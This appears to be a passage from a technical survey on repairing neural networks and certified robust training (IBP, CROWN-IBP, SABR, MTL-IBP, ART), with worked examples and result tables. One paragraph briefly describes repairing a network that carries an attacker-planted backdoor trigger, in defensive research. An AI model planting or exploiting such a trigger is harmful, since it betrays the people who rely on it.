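Gradients still help identify which weights to change. Sohn and colleagues tried to correct single misclassified images by changing a few weights in the last layer of image classifiers that they had deliberately trained too briefly. They chose the weights in three ways, ran each method 30 times, and used a search procedure to find new values. Choosing weights at random never corrected the image. Choosing by gradient corrected it in 33% of runs on traffic signs and 23% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When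 they also considered how much each weight contributed to the output, calculated as the weight multiplied by the value it received, the rates rose to 63% and 37%. So the gradient leaves out useful information about the counterexample, and some weights are better targets than others.

These repairs still had side effects. One repair, meant to stop a classifier from mistaking cats for dogs, reduced that error by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, but the classifier then got more dogs wrong. On birds mistaken for deer, retraining corrected 75% of the chosen images, compared with 44% for the targeted method. But only 20% of retraining runs corrected an image without causing an error on any of 200 previously correct ones, compared with 80% of the targeted runs.

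When nobody knows the correct weights, it is hard to judge whether a method has found the cause of an error. Aluguvelly (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, avoided this problem by deliberately damaging two working models that answer questions about images. He rescaled some rows of weights, added noise to others and reversed the sign of a few more. An AI coding agent then read the weights and wrote a program to repair them. The damage reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 83.3% to 38.5%, and the repair raised it to 83.9%.

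The agent had found an accidental clue in the extra digits of most damaged weights. The original weights used 16 bits of precision, but the calculations that damaged them produced 32-bit numbers. Aluguvelly rounded the extra digits away, which changed none of the model's answers to the test questions. After that, the agent's repairs left accuracy at 38.8%. On the larger model, most sessions still found the rescaled rows, which had unusually large or small values, but none found the noise. Ordinary training errors leave no extra digits, so the failures after rounding are probably the better guide to real repairs, although deliberate damage is an imperfect model of how training goes wrong.

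Comparing the faulty network with a good one can also give a clue about what to change. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each neuron contributes to an output in both networks, then repair the neurons whose contributions differ most. Their main example is a network with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has trained into it, which they compare with a clean version. An engineer whose network has violated a safety rule since it was first trained has no clean version to compare it with.

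### Whether a fix needs the cause

The second step of the argument is weaker than it looks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested it on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They first located facts such as "Paris is in France" with causal tracing, which distorts the word "Paris" until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original internal values in a few layers at a time. If the right answer becomes likely again, those layers carry the fact. They then edited the weights of individual layers to replace each of 652 facts with a false one.

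Hase and colleagues found that edits to a stored fact did not work best in the layers that tracing identified as carrying it, which suggests that a fix does not have to target the cause. At the layer that editing methods normally use, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information stored in others.

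*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies that the result depends on how one locates the fact. In its experiments, edits to the components that retrieve a fact were more robust than edits to the components that turn it into an answer. The latter could fail when the question was asked in another format. Knowing the cause may therefore help a fix work on untested inputs. This matters less when a verifier checks every input the property covers.

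Some methods don't look for the cause of a violation. Lin and colleagues train a network to reduce a proven bound on its worst violation over the whole input set. This made all 36 ACAS Xu networks with known violations provably safe. The new networks chose the same action as the originals on 96.1% of test inputs on average. Lin and colleagues also trained eight of the networks on counterexamples, and most of those still violated their properties when progress stopped. Boetius and colleagues had much more success with counterexamples, but they repaired one property at a time, while Lin and colleagues required each network to satisfy all the properties that applied to it.

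Repair is usually a search, which can succeed without anyone knowing why the network failed. But success only means that the network satisfies the stated property. The repaired ACAS Xu network, for example, met its rule, but the repair changed most of its other decisions. A search also requires a property that a computer can evaluate, and for images there often isn't one.

### Parts without contracts

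Programmers prove large programs correct by proving each part separately. A binary search only works on a sorted list, so one proof shows that the sorting function always returns a sorted list, and another shows that the search is correct if its input is sorted. There is no comparable specification of what each middle layer of an image classifier should compute.

*NNrepair* (2021) uses patterns of neuron activity as a substitute for a specification of what a layer should do. It records which neurons are on and off for correctly classified images of each class, then changes weights so that a misclassified image produces the pattern for its correct class. These patterns describe what the trained network already does, so they are not an independent specification.

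Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, created a contract at one point inside a network developed by Audi. The network takes camera images and suggests the next point a car should steer towards. It is too large to verify from the pixels onwards, so they verified only the last few layers. They recorded the range of values that reached these layers on training images from a section of the German A9 motorway, and assumed that the values would stay in this range on the road. In some cases they also recorded the differences between the values of neighbouring neurons, because separate ranges for each neuron were too loose. The proof covers every combination of values within the recorded limits. No proof shows that the earlier layers keep values within these limits, so the car needs a monitor that warns when a value falls outside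 them.

### Properties that nobody can write over pixels

Cheng and colleagues also had to define the input set. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends strongly right. People can easily recognise such a road, but nobody can describe it as constraints on pixels. If the input set includes every possible image, the verifier always finds counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without any texture.

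Cheng and colleagues solved this by training a second, small network, called a characterizer, on human labels to detect from the values in one of the late layers whether the road bends to the right. The verifier then searches for values for which the characterizer detects a right bend and the main network suggests steering far left. It found none within the recorded limits, which proves the property under those assumptions. They could not prove the stronger property that the network never suggests going straight on such a road, and they suspect that the fault lies in the network itself.

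The proof covers only the roads that the characterizer recognises as bending to the right, and it may miss some. If the characterizer makes mistakes, the guarantee becomes statistical. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network also behaves safely on any training images that the characterizer gets wrong.

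A characterizer also works only if the late layers contain the relevant information. When Cheng and colleagues trained one to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They think the network had discarded this information because choosing a steering point did not require it.

### Counterexamples that are not errors

Local robustness can be stated without defining "pedestrian" or "the digit 0", because it only compares the network's answers for neighbouring images. But a small change can turn an ambiguous 0 into something that looks like a 6. If the network then classifies the changed image as a 6, it violates the property, even though a person would accept that answer.

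Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They call such a counterexample a false positive. The real network does break the written rule on a false positive, but not on a spurious counterexample produced by a loose relaxation. They ran α,β-CROWN on three networks for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10 photographs. People could not check thousands of images, so the researchers used other classifiers instead, nine for the digits and 13 for the photographs. They counted an answer as reasonable if about 30% of these classifiers gave it.

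Afzal and colleagues report false positive rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, but these figures match only the first network in each group. Their full tables list 190 false positives among 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7%) and 75 among 2,231 for photographs (3.4%).

They also checked the counterexamples for one network of each kind by hand. For digits, they judged the network's answer reasonable for 79 of 695 counterexamples (11.4%, although they state 12.86%). The classifiers had identified only 35 of these 79. For photographs, the hand-checked rate was 5.7%. Most counterexamples were therefore real errors, but a repair loop that trains on all of them would sometimes teach the network that an image resembling a 6 is a 0.

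Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property for the digits network. If the other classifiers labelled the original image as either a 4 or a 9, the network could give either label for nearby images. By their own judgement, the share of false positives fell to 3.2%, and the verifier proved the property for 307 images instead of 294.

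## Training with proven bounds on the output

Certified training computes a proven upper bound on how badly the network can violate the property anywhere in the input set, and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Once the bound is low enough, the property holds for every input in the set. Counterexample-guided repair, by contrast, corrects the network at inputs found by a search.

### Why training on points gives no proof

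Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier more robust without a proof. It uses a loss, a number that is small when the correct class scores well above the others. For each training image, projected gradient descent searches the surrounding box for the image with the highest loss, and training then reduces the loss on the image it finds. That loss, L_adv, cannot exceed L*, the highest loss anywhere in the box, but it can be lower, so training may reduce L_adv while L* stays high.

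In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network on a handwritten 8. They ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an 8. An exhaustive search over the same range of allowed pixel changes found an image that the network classified as a 2.

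Other properties need a different loss. A differentiable logic, as Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, describe it, is a language for writing specifications together with rules that translate each specification into a loss. One of the best-known is DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics". *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) lists its main rules:

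- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0).
- "P and Q" becomes the sum of the losses for P and Q.
- "P or Q" becomes the product of the two losses.
- "If P then Q" becomes "not P, or Q", and DL2 turns a negated comparison such as "not (a ≤ b)" into "b < a".

The DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. For example, the ACAS Xu rule φ₂ requires at least one of the four turns to score at least as high as "clear of conflict". If "clear of conflict" scores 3 and the turns score 1, 2, 2 and 2.5, the turns fall short by 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, so the loss is 2 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. If any turn scores 3 or more, its factor is zero, which makes the loss zero. Other differentiable logics compute the loss differently. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) compares DL2 with versions based on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, and on a logic for signals that change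 over time.

Lin and colleagues point out that such losses apply only to individual inputs. A DL2 loss of zero at 10,000 sampled encounters guarantees nothing about any other encounter.

Certified training replaces the sampled point with a bound over the whole input set. A sound but incomplete verifier computes a number L_ver that is at least as high as L*, which gives

L_adv ≤ L* ≤ L_ver

Lowering the bound L_ver far enough also lowers L*. Training computes this bound for every image at every step, so the verifier has to be very fast. The bound must also have a usable gradient with respect to the weights.

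### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) meets both requirements. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose each input x_j of a layer lies within a distance r_j of a centre μ_j. In the first layer, μ is the image itself and every r_j is ε. A neuron first computes w·x + b, which equals w·μ + b at the centre. Moving x_j by at most r_j changes this value by at most |w_j| r_j, and in the worst case all the inputs push it in the same direction. The neuron's value therefore has

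centre = w·μ + b
radius = |w₁| r₁ + |w₂| r₂ + …

and lies between centre − radius and centre + radius. The ReLU comes next. Since max(0, z) never falls as z rises, the limits after the ReLU are max(0, lower limit) and max(0, upper limit). Repeating these two steps for each layer gives limits on the network's outputs. According to Gowal and colleagues, this takes about as long as running the network twice.

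The limits for each neuron in the first layer are exact. In later layers they become too wide, because IBP ignores the fact that the neurons all depend on the same input. A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the effect:

net(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

For x between 0 and 1, the output is always (x + 1) − x = 1, so the network satisfies the property "the output is at least 0.5". IBP gives the limits [1, 2] for the first neuron and [0, 1] for the second, so its limits for the difference are [1 − 1, 2 − 0] = [0, 2]. These limits do not prove the property because the lower one, 0, is less than 0.5. IBP gets 0 by combining the first neuron's value at x = 0 with the second neuron's value at x = 1, although no single input produces both.

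Other weights compute the same function:

net(x) = 1 − max(0, −x) + max(0, −x − 1)

This network also has two hidden neurons and gives the same output as the first for every real x. When x is between 0 and 1, −x and −x − 1 are never positive, so both neurons are off and their limits are [0, 0]. IBP returns [1, 1], which proves the property. Whether IBP can prove a property of a function therefore depends on the weights used to compute it.

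Gradient descent can find better weights because the limits change with them. For example, the networks max(0, ax + 1) − max(0, ax), where a lies between 0 and 1, all return exactly 1 when x is between 0 and 1, so an ordinary loss on those inputs does not depend on a. Their IBP limits, however, are 1 − a and 1 + a. Lowering a raises the lower limit, and IBP can prove the property once a is at most 0.5. Certified training makes changes of this kind throughout a network. It both makes the network more robust and moves the weights towards values for which the bounding method can prove that robustness.

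### The certified loss

Gowal and colleagues turned these limits into a training method for classifiers. For each image, they build the worst list of scores that the limits allow, in which the correct class gets its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. They then apply cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification:

loss = ln(1 + the sum of exp(y_i − y_c) over all wrong classes i)

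where y_c is the score of the correct class. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class 3 and the wrong class 2 on the original image, and the limits over the box are [2, 4] and [1, 3]. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. The certified loss uses the scores 2 and 3, which gives ln(1 + e), or about 1.31. Cross-entropy rises whenever a wrong class gains on the correct one, so no image in the box can have a loss above 1.31. If training brings the certified loss below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has the highest score even in the worst list. This proves that the network is robust around that image.

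At the last layer, Gowal and colleagues bound the differences between class scores directly, because bounding each score separately can give looser limits. Suppose the correct class scores h and a wrong class scores h − 1, where h is a neuron with limits [0, 5]. Subtracting the scores shows that the correct class always wins by 1, whereas the separate limits, [0, 5] and [−1, 4], would allow the wrong class to win by 4.

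Training with the full ε from the start tends to fail, because the radius grows from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, later measured this growth and found that most layers multiply the average radius by 10 to 100 before the ReLU is applied. Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raise ε to its target. They also minimise a mixture,

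κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss

and lower κ from 1 to 0.5 during training. When they tested the parts of their method separately, they found that the gradual increase in ε was necessary.

### How far a network adapts to its bounds

The standard measure of success at the time was verified error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the verifier finds no proof. Certified accuracy is 100% minus this figure. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues found a verified error of 8.21% when they verified with IBP alone. A computationally intensive solver that looks for exact answers lowered this only to 8.05%. IBP usually gives very loose limits on an ordinary network, so training must have moved the weights to values for which IBP gives tight limits.

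A network adapts to the specific bounding method used in training. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) verified another IBP-trained MNIST network with CROWN, which bounds neurons with straight lines and is usually much tighter than IBP. At ε = 0.3, the verified error rose from 10.68% with IBP to 65.26% with CROWN. This may be partly because CROWN's lower line can fall below zero for an unstable neuron (one that can be both on and off within the box), whereas IBP's lower limit stays at zero. A proof can therefore fail on a robust network because the verifier doesn't suit it.

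In 2018, IBP reduced the best verified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 19.32% to 8.05%, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%. Gowal's team told Zhang and colleagues that the CIFAR-10 result had required an extra adversarial loss, and that the verified error without it was 72.91%. IBP was also fast. One pass through the MNIST data took 3.5 seconds for a small network, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a competing method with linear bounds.

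### CROWN-IBP: linear bounds for the difficult early stage

IBP gives its loosest limits at the beginning of training, and Zhang and colleagues report that training with IBP alone frequently diverged. Linear bounds are tighter but slow, because CROWN normally computes them separately for every hidden neuron. CROWN-IBP, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, uses IBP for the hidden neurons and computes linear bounds only for the final output:

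1. A forward pass with IBP gives limits for every hidden neuron.
2. If the limits show that a neuron is always on, its ReLU simply returns z, and if it is always off, it returns 0. For an unstable neuron, the limits determine one line above the ReLU curve and one below it.
3. A backward pass starts at the last layer and substitutes these expressions one layer at a time, until the bound on each score difference is a linear function of the input.
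4. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because each input only has to move to one end of its range.

The first toy network, max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), shows why this helps. IBP bounds the inputs to the two ReLUs by [1, 2] and [0, 1], so both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged. CROWN-IBP therefore replaces the ReLUs with x + 1 and x, the x cancels in the subtraction, and the bound is exactly 1. This proves the property without changing the weights.

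With k classes, the backward pass takes roughly k times as long as an ordinary pass, so about ten times as long for MNIST. When CROWN is applied to every neuron, the factor is the number of layers multiplied by the number of neurons per layer.

During training, Zhang and colleagues use a weighted average of the two bounds,

(1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound

and usually lower β from 1 to 0 as ε rises. The average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so the certified loss still limits the worst case. They move back to IBP because training on linear bounds seemed to keep the weights too small when ε was large. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, describe a wider pattern of this kind, in which loose intervals often train better networks than tighter relaxations do.

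On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout and reduced the verified error from IBP's 55.88% to 46.03%. Kaulen and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues (2021) with shortening the period in which ε has to rise, and also improving the results, by changing how training starts and adding normalisation layers and a penalty.

### SABR: small boxes around attacks

Networks trained with IBP were easy to verify but misclassified many ordinary images. Müller and colleagues attributed this to the errors that build up when IBP carries a large box through the network. The certified loss then becomes much higher than the real worst case, and training changes the network more than robustness requires. Their method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), computes the bound over a small part of the box:

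1. Projected gradient descent searches the full box of radius ε for an image with a high loss.
2. SABR places a smaller box of radius λε around that image, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If the small box sticks out of the full one, SABR moves it back inside.
3. IBP computes the certified loss over the small box only.

With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.05 in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

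In the first toy network, the input set [0, 1] is a box of radius 0.5. Over a smaller box of radius τ inside it, IBP gives the limits 1 − 2τ and 1 + 2τ. With λ = 0.1, τ is 0.05 and the limits are 0.9 and 1.1. The lower limit is well above 0.5, so training should barely change the weights, which were already correct. Shrinking the box tightens the limits even more in deep networks. Müller and colleagues proved, under an assumption that fits trained networks, that the average radius after a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the radius before it. A box with a tenth of the radius therefore produces less than a tenth of the error.

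The SABR loss is unsound because the small box may not contain the worst input. The loss can therefore be lower than L*, and even a very low value does not prove robustness over the full box. Müller and colleagues say this and use MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, to obtain their proofs after training. Their reported certified accuracy is still sound because it counts only images for which MN-BaB proved robustness over the full box.

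This approach works only with a strong verifier. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the share of images that IBP could verify fell quickly. The share that MN-BaB could verify rose at first because the networks became more accurate, then fell once training did too little to tighten the bounds.

They also counted how many neurons were always on, always off or unstable on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, averaged over the boxes around the test images:

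| Training method | Always on | Always off | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| SABR | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.7% |
| Adversarial training | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

Branch-and-bound may have to split on each unstable neuron, so the table helps explain why adversarially trained networks are so hard to verify. The table probably exaggerates the contrast, because Müller and colleagues computed the limits with IBP, which is loose on networks that were not trained for it. The high share of neurons that are always off after IBP training fits the toy example, where the provable weights switched both neurons off.

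Small boxes can also help with other kinds of networks. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) tests them on a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. Boxes with a tenth of the full radius reduced the baseline error from 0.0062 to 0.0054, but reduced the certified error only from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

### MTL-IBP: a weighted sum of two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, found a simpler way to get the same benefit. Their method, MTL-IBP, runs an attack, computes the IBP bound over the full box, and adds the two losses:

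(1 − α) × L_adv + α × L_ver

The weight α in MTL-IBP stays constant during training. Like λ in SABR, it sets where the loss falls between the adversarial loss (at 0) and the IBP loss (at 1). De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it rises continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss as a single parameter increases. They proved that SABR and MTL-IBP are both expressive.

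The MTL-IBP loss is unsound for the same reason as SABR's. L_adv is at most L* and L_ver is at least L*, so their weighted sum can fall on either side. Suppose L_adv is 0.5, L* is 0.9 and L_ver is 5. With α = 0.01 the loss is 0.545, which underestimates the worst case. The proofs again come from branch-and-bound after training. (Gowal and colleagues' mixture of ordinary and certified loss is not a strict upper bound either. However, the certified part has half the weight at the end of training, and IBP alone finds nearly all the proofs.)

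The best value of α depends strongly on ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, De Palma and colleagues got the best balance at around 0.5. With ε = 2/255, the best values lay between 0.001 and 0.01, so the certified loss had a weight of 1% or less. Branch-and-bound can make up for loose bounds when the box is small, but it is less effective when the box is large, so training has to make the bounds tighter.

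De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss L* by running branch-and-bound for 15 seconds per score difference. The networks with the best results were often not those whose training loss came closest to this estimate, although many researchers had assumed that the loss should match L* as closely as possible. Results were better when the loss overestimated L* at ε = 2/255 and underestimated it at ε = 8/255. Two other ways of combining L_adv and L_ver did about as well as MTL-IBP, which suggests that the exact formula matters less than being able to adjust the balance between the two losses.

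The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255 that Müller et al. and De Palma et al. published for the four methods. The IBP row uses Shi's improved version.

| Method | What the certified part of the loss covers | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | The whole box | 66.8% | 52.9% |
| CROWN-IBP | The whole box, with some linear bounds | 71.5% | 54.0% |
| SABR | A small box around an attack | 79.2% | 62.8% |
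| MTL-IBP | The whole box, at a low weight beside an attack | 80.1% | 63.2% |

These scores date from 2019 to 2023 and no longer show the best each method can do. They are also slightly too high, because De Palma and colleagues chose their settings on the same images they used for the final test, which they say seems to be standard practice in the field. Kaulen and colleagues tuned all four methods equally in 2026 and found smaller differences between them than the original papers suggested.

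### Training that only makes verification cheaper

If a verifier supplies the proof after training, the training itself can aim to make verification easier. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) does this by targeting two properties of the network. The first is weight sparsity, meaning that many weights are zero. Increasing sparsity alone made some previously intractable verification problems tractable. The second is ReLU stability, meaning that few neurons are unstable.

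Xiao and colleagues add a penalty for unstable neurons to the loss. In their experiments, having fewer unstable neurons made verification 4 to 13 times faster, in addition to the speedup from sparsity.

The penalty contains no bound on the network's output, so, as Gowal and colleagues note, nobody knows during training how many images the verifier will be able to prove robust. A network can also have perfectly stable neurons and still misclassify every image, so the penalty must be combined with another loss that makes the network accurate and robust. Its advantage is that it works with many training methods and verifiers. It also produced strong results for its time. A network trained this way had the 19.32% verified error on MNIST that IBP reduced to 8.05%.

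### ART: training on whole input regions

In image classification, certified training lowers the bounds around training images, but each new image still needs its own proof. A safety rule such as φ₂ has one fixed input set, so training can cover all of it. Lin and colleagues do this with Abstraction Refinement-guided Training (ART).

ART measures how far an output is from satisfying the property. Like DL2, it handles combinations of conditions, but it takes the larger of two distances for "and" and the smaller for "or". Unlike DL2, ART applies the measure to every output that the bounds allow over a whole region of inputs, and takes the largest distance. If that distance is zero, no input in the region can violate the property.

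The region may be very large, which makes this difficult. For the small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object, IBP gives "report" a score between −4.25 and 6.25 and "ignore" a score between 0.125 and 7.625 over all the speeds and angles that the property covers. "Ignore" might therefore win by as much as 11.875. Cutting both input ranges in half gives four smaller regions, and "ignore" can win by at most 9.125 in any of them. Every input lies in one of the four regions, so the higher figure was partly due to imprecise intervals. Training on it would have pushed the weights to correct a violation that does not exist.

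ART therefore divides the input set while it trains the network:

1. It computes a bound on the worst violation in each region.
2. If every bound is zero and the ordinary loss is low enough, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the bounds and the ordinary loss.
4. It cuts the regions with the largest bounds in half, choosing the input that appears to affect the bound most, and returns to step 1.

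This doesn't weaken the proof, because the regions together always cover the whole input set. For the small network, ART reached zero after 11 rounds with 76 regions.

For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues used linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals. They created up to 5,000 regions before training and split as many as 200 regions further in each round. The original training data were not public, so they drew 10,000 random inputs and labeled them with the original networks' answers. Training took 69 seconds per network on average. The table compares ART with a version that did not split the regions further. Agreement is the average share of test inputs on which the new network chose the same action as the original.

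| Networks | Version | Provably safe | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | ART | 100% | 96.1% |
| 36 unsafe | Without dividing | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| 9 already safe | ART | 100% | 96.3% |
| 9 already safe | Without dividing | 88.9% | 94.3% |

Agreement is an imperfect measure for the unsafe networks because some of their original answers break the rules. The nine safe networks are a cleaner test, since they needed no correction. ART still changed 3.7% of their decisions on average, probably in part because it used only 10,000 training examples.

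ART was less successful on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network had to satisfy 500 properties, each covering the area around one data point. The original network satisfied 328. After 100 passes through the data, ART had proved 481 and training had stopped improving. Accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%. Training without dividing the regions proved only 420 properties and reached an accuracy of 86.3%. A loss of zero would have proved all 500 properties, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach it.

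## What certified training costs and what it cannot prove

Certified training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs. The best ordinary classifiers label over 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, 2021), while the best certified networks in the last table reached about 80%. The loss could come from poorly chosen settings, from the bounds used in training, or from the task itself, since some images may be too ambiguous for any classifier to handle robustly.

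### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each certified training method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, such as λ in SABR and α in MTL-IBP. Researchers usually published results for one or two settings per method, so a new method could look better than an old one when it only struck a different balance between the two accuracies.

Kaulen and colleagues compared the methods by their Pareto fronts. A setting is on the front unless another setting improves ordinary or certified accuracy without lowering the other. For example, a setting that gives 80% ordinary and 64% certified accuracy drops out if another gives 81% and 64%, but stays if the other gives 81% and 63%.

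Kaulen and colleagues found the fronts with an automated search. It fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far, predicts both accuracies for new settings, and trains a network with the settings expected to improve the front most. They ran three searches of 100 networks each for every method and benchmark, tuning all the settings together, including the learning rate, the attack strength and the number of passes over which ε rises. Running branch-and-bound on every network would have taken too long, so the search relied on the images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify quickly. Afterwards, α,β-CROWN verified a selection of the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. This took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where a limit of 100 seconds would have given the same front in 208 hours.

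The table shows results for each method on CIFAR-10 at two settings, which Kaulen and colleagues chose for comparison with earlier publications. Each pair of numbers gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.4% / 55.5% and 69.2% / 56.0% | 52.6% / 35.1% and 51.0% / 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.8% / 59.9% and 76.3% / 60.9% | 55.1% / 33.8% and 52.5% / 34.4% |
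| SABR | 82.0% / 64.1% and 80.2% / 64.4% | 56.1% / 34.3% and 54.9% / 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.0% / 64.0% and 79.9% / 64.5% | 55.3% / 34.5% and 54.2% / 35.3% |

The older methods had been poorly tuned. At 2/255, better settings raised CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy by about 5 points and its certified accuracy by about 6. In the original papers, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 9.3 points above CROWN-IBP's, but the best figures in the table are only 3.6 points apart. This is partly because later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss that Gowal and colleagues used. Kaulen and colleagues found that both IBP and CROWN-IBP need this shift to perform well.

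At 2/255, SABR does best when ordinary accuracy matters most, while MTL-IBP gives the highest certified accuracy, by only 0.1 points. The same division is clearer on TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, where MTL-IBP certified 30.7% of images, up from the previous best of 27.7%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the newer methods are better at small radii than their published scores suggested.

Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. IBP reached a certified accuracy of 32.0% in 2018, and the best figure in the table, also from IBP, is 35.4%. According to Kaulen and colleagues, IBP and CROWN-IBP lead on the full fronts at high ordinary accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP lead at high certified accuracy. The settings in the table don't show this pattern, so the order of the methods at this radius probably means little.

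All these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues also chose their settings on the test images. When they instead chose the settings on a separate fifth of the training images, the CIFAR-10 fronts were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255. Holding these images back may have left fewer for training, which could account for some of the drop.

### Why loose bounds train better networks

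All four methods rely on IBP, the loosest of the common relaxations. A tighter relaxation proves more about a finished network, so one would expect it to train better networks too. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by training the same networks with five relaxations and certifying each with the relaxation used to train it.

They measured tightness on a single MNIST network trained without regard to robustness. For each relaxation, they plotted the share of images it could certify against the radius ε and took the area under the curve. They also considered continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is continuous if a tiny change in the weights always causes only a tiny change in the bound. Its sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights.

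| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitivity | Certified, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Certified, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% | Out of memory |

hBox uses intervals only for unstable neurons and treats the others exactly, and DeepZ encloses each unstable neuron between two parallel lines. The CROWN-IBP row is for training with its linear bounds throughout, without the usual move back to IBP.

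hBox is always tighter than IBP, so on any given network it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best weights for IBP would therefore score at least as well with hBox, and a perfect optimiser would find hBox weights that score at least that high. In practice, training with hBox gave a lower score than training with IBP, which means that gradient descent failed to find good weights that exist.

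A small network based on one by Jovanović and colleagues shows how a jump in the bound sends gradient descent in the wrong direction. Its output is max(0, x + w) + 1, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, at x = −1. To compute a lower bound, CROWN replaces the ReLU with a line below its curve, either 0 or z, where z = x + w is the ReLU's input. It uses z if the range of z extends further above zero than below, and 0 otherwise.

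When w is 0 or less, CROWN uses the constant 0 and the bound is 1, which is exact. When w is slightly above 0, it uses z instead, and the bound becomes the lowest value of x + w + 1, which is w. Moving w from 0 to 0.01 therefore lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01, although the network hardly changes. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump. It is zero on the left, where the bound is flat. On the right, the bound rises with w, so gradient descent increases w, moving it further from the values where the bound is exact. IBP's lower bound for this network is 1 for every w in the range.

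To define sensitivity, Jovanović and colleagues shift all the first-layer weights by δ in the direction of the gradient and write the bound as a function of δ. With IBP and hBox, this function consists of straight pieces. The other three relaxations use an upper line with slope u/(u − l) for a neuron with limits l and u. Since l and u depend on δ, the bound becomes a ratio of two polynomials whose degree rises with each layer. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the upper limit on the degree is 60,000 for CROWN and DeepZ. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

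The best evidence that jumps do harm comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's limits before every ReLU, either smoothly or with jumps. They made the versions with jumps tighter than the smooth one. With a large amount of widening, the smooth version certified 80.0% of MNIST images after training, the version with the fewest jumps 81.8%, and the version with the most jumps only 57.0%. With half as much widening, all versions were within about one point of each other, so jumps matter only when they are large enough.

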